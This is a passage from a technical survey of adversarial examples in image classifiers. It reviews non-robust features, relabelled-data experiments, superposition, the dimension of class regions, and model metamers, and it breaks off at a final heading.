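For example, let μ be (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The best rule has weights (1, 20). It is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.25 from each class's mean. Setting λ to 1 changes the weights to about (0.38, 0.18), which raises that distance to 0.99 and lowers accuracy to 86.3%.

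The smallest change that moves (1, 0.2) across the best rule's boundary takes it to about (0.99, −0.05). Someone who could see only the first coordinate would notice almost no change. No rule is more accurate on this data, so the nearby boundary is not a sign of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin would call such a crossing a type 1 adversarial example, because the classifier's boundary tilts no further than that of the most accurate classifier.

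### A training set where every label looks wrong

These calculations show how non-robust features could explain adversarial examples. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly so that the network returns that class.
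3. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on clean pictures with their correct labels.

A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". If the perturbations worked only through quirks of the first network, the new network would learn those quirks and do no better than guessing on clean pictures.

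In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its new label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target. All the dog pictures might get the label "horse", for example, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call them horses in the final test.

Two papers from 2026 repeated the experiment. Crawford and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with both kinds of target. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues) used five medical image datasets with random targets only. Restricted ImageNet, in the second row of the table, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

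| Experiment | Ordinary training | Random targets | Fixed targets | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% | 10% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% | 10% |
| Mouton and colleagues, tissue slides | 88.6% | 59.2% | not tested | 11% |

All the new networks did far better than guessing. The fixed-target results are more surprising, because in that training set a picture's visible content reliably predicts its new label. The new networks could have learned only that relationship, and they would then have misclassified almost every clean picture.

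The new network can have a different design from the first. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often the first network's adversarial examples also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Both results make sense if the networks rely on the same patterns in the data.

### How a perturbation can carry a lesson

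A linear classifier shows how a new network can learn from such pictures. Let ŵ be the first classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let the target t be +1 or −1. The most effective L2 perturbation towards the target is εtŵ. Now multiply each of the N perturbed pictures by its new label and take the average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\,(x_i + \varepsilon\, t_i\, \hat w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\, x_i + \varepsilon\, \hat w.$$

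If the targets are random, the pictures in the first term largely cancel, while the second term stays the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 norm of about 30, so averaging 50,000 of them with random signs leaves a remainder of about 30/√50,000 = 0.13. The perturbations in the original CIFAR-10 experiment had a norm of up to 0.5. A nearest-centroid classifier trained on these pictures would therefore have a boundary close to the first classifier's and label clean pictures in much the same way.

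Fixed targets are harder to explain. With two classes, each t is the opposite of the true label y, so the first term becomes −m, where m is the average of yx. This term points towards the wrong answers, and it sets the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier whenever ε is smaller than the length of m. Deep networks must be doing something other than averaging. Perhaps the added pattern is more consistent from picture to picture than the visible shapes are, which would make it easier to learn.

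*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano et al., 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, even perturbations that alter only a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. The proof assumes that the training examples are at right angles to one another. Real photographs are not, so the theory supports the mechanism but does not predict the accuracies in the table.

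Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a new network can learn even from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. For example, a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agree that knowledge passes between networks this way, but reply that the knowledge has to be useful on clean pictures, or the new network would fail the final test.

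### Visible evidence that leaks in

The linear calculation also shows a weakness of the experiment with random targets. The vector ŵ contains everything the first classifier uses, including patterns that people can see. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by only 0.1.

With random targets, the pictures labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and dogs at −0.9, which average 0.1. Those labelled "dog" average −0.1. The feature had no correlation with the random labels before the attack, but now has a slight one that a new network can learn. If the experiment instead swaps all the labels, the pictures labelled "cat" are all dogs at −0.9, so the feature's correlation with the labels is the reverse of what it was in the original pictures.

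Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten linear features taken from a robust classifier. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean pictures. This is 13.5 points above guessing, or about a quarter of the 53-point advantage that Ilyas and colleagues reported for random targets. More of that advantage could come from robust features that a linear classifier cannot use. With fixed targets, accuracy was 6.8%, which is below guessing, so the linear test gives no sign of leakage in that case.

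Goh concludes that the fixed-target result is better supported and that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it. The medical results of Mouton and colleagues warrant more caution because they come only from random targets.

Goh also found a problem with the definition. In one example, a robust feature r always equals the label, and a useless quantity u is randomly 1 or −1, but a tiny perturbation can change u by 5. Their scaled sum, (r + u)/√2, has a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of −2.8. It counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its useful information comes from r. A network that relied on this sum would be defective, because it would change its label when u changed, even though nothing that predicts the class had changed.

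Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as the full explanation. If perturbations changed only useless quantities like u, r would still match the old class, and the new network would learn to connect r with the wrong label. It would then fail on clean pictures, but in the experiment it did not.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

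*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects these comments and replies in the online journal *Distill*. In another contribution, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain almost nothing a new network can use.

He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, that differed only in their random starting weights. Instead of just pushing f towards the target t, his attack also kept the other networks on the original label y:

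$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

A perturbation that added a widely used pattern from the target class would change the other networks' outputs and increase the second term, so the search tends to find perturbations that affect only f. Nakkiran compared these with ordinary PGD perturbations by repeating the fixed-target experiment with both, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5.

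| Result | PGD, L-infinity | Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | PGD, L2 | Nakkiran's attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network returns the target | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Freshly trained network returns the target | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the examples gives clean pictures their correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| The same network gives them the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

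Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. The last row counts clean pictures that received the wrong label assigned to their class in training, which is the label a network would give if it had learned the pictures' visible content. The new network trained with his perturbations learned mostly this visible content. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test and got 7.8% accuracy on clean pictures with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, close to the accuracy of guessing.

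These crossings are model defects by either standard, because people see no change of class and the perturbation adds almost no evidence that would change the best rule's answer.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result, but replied that fixing such bugs will not make networks robust if other adversarial examples come from useful features. They noted that networks in their own fixed-target experiment gave clean pictures the correct label more often than the shifted one, which suggests that the faint patterns outweighed the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD results agree for the L2 attack (33.2% correct against 27.3% shifted) but not for the L-infinity attack (23.7% correct against 40.4% shifted). How much a new network learns from the faint patterns therefore depends on the attack that produced them.

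Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% have the wrong label. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 10,000 pictures almost perfectly, including the wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to make it reclassify nearly every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the training set, the network was robust. Overfitting to wrong labels had caused the vulnerability, much as it did with Tanay and Griffin's half-black pictures.

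### How common each kind is

Nakkiran had to search for perturbations that classifiers learn nothing from, so his results do not show how often ordinary attacks produce them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by testing perturbations on four other networks. They compared the change in those networks' outputs with the typical difference between their outputs for clean pictures of the two classes. If the change was less than a tenth as large, the perturbation had probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful perturbations fell below this threshold at a budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

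Adversarial examples made with Nakkiran's method are also more fragile than ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training to both kinds. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with a budget of 16/255, kept their target label 95% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time, and 86% returned to the original label.

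Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, reduces only one of these weaknesses. At 3/255, it cut the share of network-specific perturbations from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change a pattern that the networks shared stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Accuracy under attack at 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, so most of the vulnerability remained even though the method had removed many of the bugs.

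By this measure, minimal perturbations are more likely to exploit a quirk of one network than attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which mostly change patterns that other networks share. But the test cannot show that these patterns come from the photographs, since networks of the same design could share a flaw. The relabelled-data experiment is better evidence that they do, because a shared flaw that predicts nothing would not help a new network classify clean pictures.

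### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features should make them safer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture x, they started from an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to x:

$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

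where g is the output of that layer. They gave the result the label of x. The rebuilt picture should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any others come from the unrelated picture and so do not predict the label.

A network trained on these pictures in the standard way was more robust than one trained on the originals. When the researchers rebuilt the pictures with a standard network instead, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the data contribute to adversarial vulnerability, since the network's design and training method stayed the same.

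Later tests found that the protection was limited. Crawford and colleagues report these accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean pictures | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
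| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

To find out why, they used the network in the third row to rebuild the pictures. The results looked like the unrelated starting pictures with faint noise, as they do when a standard network is used. The third network had evidently gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features contain smaller non-robust ones, which standard training can pick out again. Cleaning the data therefore does not replace adversarial training.

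### Do the patterns help other kinds of learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that predicting labels is too narrow a test of usefulness. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a class. They think a useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

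They tried three training methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. After each, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs. They divided its accuracy by that of a network trained with the same method on ordinary pictures, then took the lowest ratio across these three methods and supervised learning.

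On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The two were nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823, when Li and colleagues calculated the ratio from the original supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues. The difference was not limited to patterns from supervised networks, since patterns extracted from a contrastive network gave another contrastive network 60% accuracy but a supervised one only 19%.

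Similarly, adversarial examples made with one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks of other designs, but seldom fooled networks trained in another way, even those with the same design. This divide was not absolute. An attack based on the full contrastive loss left classification accuracy at 70%, and a simplified version lowered it to 33%.

This is good evidence that the patterns matter much more to some learners than to others, but weaker evidence that they are not real. A perturbed picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog, and training without labels does not push a network to favour the faint pattern over the dog. Robust features have an advantage in this comparison, because the rebuilt pictures visibly resemble the class on their label.

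The backdoor comparison is also imperfect, because someone has to plant a backdoor and it predicts nothing in clean pictures. The patterns learned in the fixed-target experiment predict the labels of clean pictures, so they must occur there naturally. They can be valid evidence for a label even if they don't help fill in a hidden patch.

### Valid for one source of pictures

A pattern may also predict the class only in images from the same source. Mouton and colleagues tested this by blurring and compressing medical images, changing their contrast and adding noise. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally.

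| Pictures | Standard, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Standard, altered | Adversarially trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The standard networks were 10 to 12 points more accurate on clean pictures, probably because they could also use the fragile patterns, but 21 to 33 points less accurate on altered pictures. The exception was chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, where adversarial training did not give the best results on altered pictures.

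Mouton and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two kinds of network based on where a hospital will use them. They altered the pictures artificially, and training on altered pictures might have helped the standard networks, so the gap between scans from two real hospitals could be smaller.

### Artefacts

The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* that some of these patterns may be artefacts, a third option in a debate that has so far treated them as either real evidence or meaningless flaws. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. It recurs under the same conditions, so it is not random noise, but it is not simply a property of the thing observed either.

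One of his examples is the Doppler effect. As a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, and someone who doesn't know about the effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed. A listener who understands the effect can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the same principle.

Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal that has a sudden jump. The sum overshoots the signal next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height there.

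A non-robust feature could similarly help a network predict "ostrich" in ordinary photographs because of how the network processes them, yet be a poor guide to whether an altered picture contains an ostrich. The relabelled-data experiment cannot exclude this, because an artefact can also predict the label on clean pictures, and a second network that processes pictures in the same way can learn it. Several designs learn from the same perturbations, which makes an artefact of a single design less likely. Li and colleagues' results are more compatible with artefacts of supervised learning in general.

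Buckner also does not think that a pattern must be an artefact just because people cannot see it. He draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not explain why scientists should expect the next one to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice categories that lead to successful predictions. He also expected mature sciences to replace some of those intuitive categories with better ones.

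Neural networks might find some of the better predictive patterns that people do not see. Buckner gives the example of protein folding, where the AI system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. Later work suggested that such networks may rely on complex "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features because they predict well but people may be unable to understand them. If so, discarding every pattern that people cannot see could mean discarding scientific knowledge.

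Buckner proposes classifying non-robust features and studying each type, so that researchers can decide which to keep. Some of this work has begun with ordinary pictures. Menn and colleagues found that averaging perturbations from many networks can reveal a shape that people recognise. A pattern that predicts labels well on clean photographs is worth investigating, but until researchers know where it comes from, that success is not enough to justify the new label on a perturbed photograph.

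## What the vulnerability shows about internal representations

A network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the label. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, for example, turns every picture into 512 activations, and the network chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes using only those numbers. Each picture is therefore a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a perturbation can change the label only by moving that point across a boundary. One recent explanation of adversarial examples is that networks crowd too many features into such spaces. Another is that the region a network assigns to each class is far larger than the set of pictures people would recognize as that class.

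### Features that share dimensions

Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ in a picture and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. The activations h are then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

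If all the directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. A network that stores more features than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The sum is then no longer zero, and researchers call it interference.

Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures because most features are absent from any one picture, so the sum has few terms. An attacker can raise many features slightly so that their interference adds up. Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising those 100 features by 0.05 each raises the first feature's reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, while raising the first feature itself by 0.05 adds only 0.05. This is the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to features instead of pixels.

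Crowding features together also brings boundaries closer. In a simple example, n feature directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, and the feature with the highest reading decides the label. If one feature is active with strength 1, the smallest shift that makes its neighbour tie is sin(180°/n), which is 0.71 for 4 features, 0.38 for 8 and 0.20 for 16. If every feature had its own dimension, the distance would stay at 0.71 however many there were. These are distances between activations, and the earlier layers determine how large a change to the pixels each one requires.

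Even four directions can cause errors when more than one feature is active. Suppose classes A, B, C and D point right, up, left and down. A and C then share a line, so A's score is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C. If an input has evidence of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C and D, the network correctly classifies it as A. If an attacker raises the evidence for C to 0.2, A's score drops to 0.8 and the network classifies the input as B, although the evidence for A is unchanged and still the strongest. The evidence for C has no bearing on the choice between A and B, which may be one reason why perturbations often look like noise.

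### Toy networks and a ResNet

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They studied small networks that compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features per dimension, and their vulnerability to adversarial examples rose at almost the same rate. They were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, because other good explanations do not involve superposition.

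Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing a network's superposition changes its vulnerability, and whether making a network more robust changes its superposition. Their toy networks passed 100 features through 20 hidden units. By varying how often the features were active, they produced 30 networks with different amounts of superposition, then attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. New networks adversarially trained on the same kinds of data stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between their features was about half that in the standard networks.

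Vulnerability depended on how the features were arranged as well as how many there were. It dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and they had to estimate it indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. With 8, 16 or 32 entries per image, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks stored fewer overlapping features. There may be another explanation, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. The units of a robust network may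 vary together more, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the network's last block, the average number of active entries rose from 126 for clean pictures to 351 for pictures perturbed with PGD. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once, but any unusual activations might take more entries to describe. A one-step attack raised the average only to 128, though one-step attacks can also fool standard networks.

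### Errors with a known right answer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) invented a task with an exact rule for the correct label, so they didn't need human judges. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer with m dimensions, where m is less than k. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's label without changing the correct label, so every success was a model defect.

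If W is the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and w_j and w_t are the directions along which the network reads class j and a target class t, the most efficient perturbation from j towards t is

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_t - w_j).$$

PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Much of this agreement is to be expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

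The control experiments are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. They also forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

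Superposition may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If the feature directions of two networks differ only by a rotation, the features overlap by the same amounts in both, so the same perturbations work best on both. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different starting weights to store 7 classes in 2 dimensions. When the evidence for each class varied independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

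A perturbation can fool many networks without justifying the new label, because networks trained on similar data may make the same compromises. The perturbations in these experiments did contain some real evidence, though, because the formula typically raises the evidence for the target class along with everything else, but not enough to make that class correct. A new network trained on such examples could therefore learn something true from them, as in the relabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation of that experiment but did not test it. Superposition and non-robust features may therefore belong to one explanation that covers both how networks store patterns and which patterns the data contain.

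### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that changes the classification from truck to car also affects the scores of the other classes; in one example it lowered "horse" and raised "ship". They predicted these side effects using only the overlaps between class directions, and compared the predictions with how strongly each perturbation pushed on each score. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10.

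| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on clean pictures | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The predictions were good only when the last layer was much narrower than usual. They were poor when it had ten dimensions for ten classes, and most CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions there. Those wider networks are still easy to fool, so overlap between class directions in the last layer is unlikely to be the main reason. Features may overlap more in earlier layers, but the researchers do not know those features' directions in advance. Overlap in the last layer is a more plausible explanation for ImageNet networks such as ResNet-18, which have more classes than dimensions in that layer.

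The correlation also describes the side effects of a successful attack, not how small the attack can be. Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0 without inserting a narrow layer. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations dropped from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that common forms of regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. In the digit experiments of Tanay and Griffin, however, strong decay forced attackers to use larger perturbations. Both findings can hold despite the apparent conflict, because a network may have a distant class boundary even when the side effects of attacking it are easy to predict.

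Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most when a network has little capacity for its features.

### The size of a class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the regions in pixel space instead. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, keeping every value between black and white, until the probability passes 90%.

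They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a value of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions and only 1.035 times in twenty. For regions with very many dimensions, this method underestimates d unless the sample is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower limits.

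The class regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two measures gave about 10 and 20. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues describe networks and people as exponentially misaligned. They argue that a class region this large passes close to every picture, so a small perturbation can reach it.

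The estimates depend heavily on the starting point. Random noise varies equally and independently in every pixel, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If the search changes the noise only slightly, the samples' ratio will be almost as high. The comparison with people is also uneven because it uses photographs that people had taken, not every input they would accept as a cat, such as a cat photograph with a little random noise added. Still, the results show that standard networks confidently assign classes to inputs that look like static, which people would not do.

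### CLIP and a meaningless prompt

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how well the picture matches the phrase. The researchers searched for pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom".

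At full resolution, the resulting pictures had a participation ratio of over 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same scenes. Replacing the phrase with a string of random letters, as a control, gave about the same participation ratio, and all the samples looked like noise. For pictures of CIFAR-10 size, the participation ratio was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck".

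The control limits what these figures can show about CLIP's knowledge. CLIP can pick out photographs of bedrooms, yet the set of pictures that match "bedroom" is no more compact than the set that matches a meaningless string. The threshold of 0.6 is also unusually high. Real pictures typically score only about 0.3 for a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, so the threshold excludes most photographs of cats. When CLIP classifies a picture, it compares several phrases and chooses the best match, even if that match scores well below 0.6.

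### Eighteen networks and the question of cause

If large class regions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found that the regions' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. In the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the 10 for real photographs. As dimension fell, the distance from random noise to the class region grew, and it closely tracked the distance from real photographs. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

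Recognisable samples were rare. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios of the ten classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the researchers recognised none of the samples. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, they recognised a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with ratios between 80 and 140. They judged these pictures themselves. The search also stops at 90% probability, so it may miss some of what a network has learned. Longer searches by Helland and VanHoudnos turned noise into recognisable animals for several robust networks.

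The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and nobody in this study altered the dimension directly. Robustness could instead cause the lower dimension. If adversarial training simply makes a network less sensitive to its input, the search must change the noise much more before the network becomes confident, and the samples lose much of the noise's high dimension. A more direct test would be to train a network to have compact class regions without using adversarial examples, and then attack it.

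Salvatore and colleagues derive a causal link only in a simplified model. They replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random picture is then roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For CIFAR-10, the first term falls from about 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. The second term depends on the radii. In their simulation, these are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3, and the term is 0 at d = 20 and about 11 at d = 3,060. The total therefore falls from 509 to 13. Salvatore and colleagues report a fall to about 50, and the difference probably arises because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

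Both figures are small compared with 512, the average squared distance between two random pictures, but they are not small for adversarial examples. A squared distance of 13 is a distance of 3.6, whereas perturbations of length 0.25 fooled Paiton and colleagues' standard network on almost every picture. The model explains why a larger region should be closer, but not why real boundaries are as close as they are.

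High dimension is also not sufficient for vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier sorts pictures that are random on the left and either black or white on the right. Each of its two class regions fills half the input space. If its scores are steep enough, a tiny shift in brightness makes it confident about a picture of pure noise, so the sampling method would report nearly the maximum dimension. But changing its answer for a real picture from either class requires turning the whole right half grey. A region can therefore be close to noise and far from real pictures, although the two distances went together in the networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested.

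### Do robust networks represent pictures more as people do?

The most robust networks had the most recognisable samples, which suggests that adversarial training brings a network's internal representations closer to human ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined this with ResNet-50 networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). As in the picture-rebuilding experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, they changed one photograph until the last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to another photograph.

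With a standard network, the altered photograph usually still looked like the original, but with an adversarially trained network it came to look like the other photograph, even when that photograph's class was absent from the training data. The researchers could match the standard network's activations closely even when they limited how much the pixels could change, whereas the robust network required changes far larger than any used in its training. Two pictures with similar activations in a robust network therefore tend to look similar to people, and this holds well beyond the small distances that the training covers.

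Single units were also easier to interpret in the robust network. Engstrom and colleagues changed pictures to maximise one unit's activation at a time, then judged the results by eye. Each unit in the robust network produced a recognisable pattern that stayed much the same whatever the starting picture, while the standard network's results were mostly meaningless to people.

In the study of vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to an observer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks by starting from noise and changing it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both pictures the same label. In each experiment, about twenty people saw the metamers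 and chose among 16 categories.

People easily recognised metamers made from the early layers of all ten standard networks in the main tests, but recognition fell to near chance for the last layers. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and networks that recognise spoken words. The late-layer metamers from the spoken-word networks sounded like noise.

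Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit. But people still recognised the late metamers of every network much less often than the original photographs. More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. In another comparison, two networks modified in different ways were equally robust, but one had far more recognisable metamers. Reznik and colleagues likewise found that more robust networks did not agree with people more often. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how humanlike an adversarially trained network is.

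### What a vulnerable network has learned

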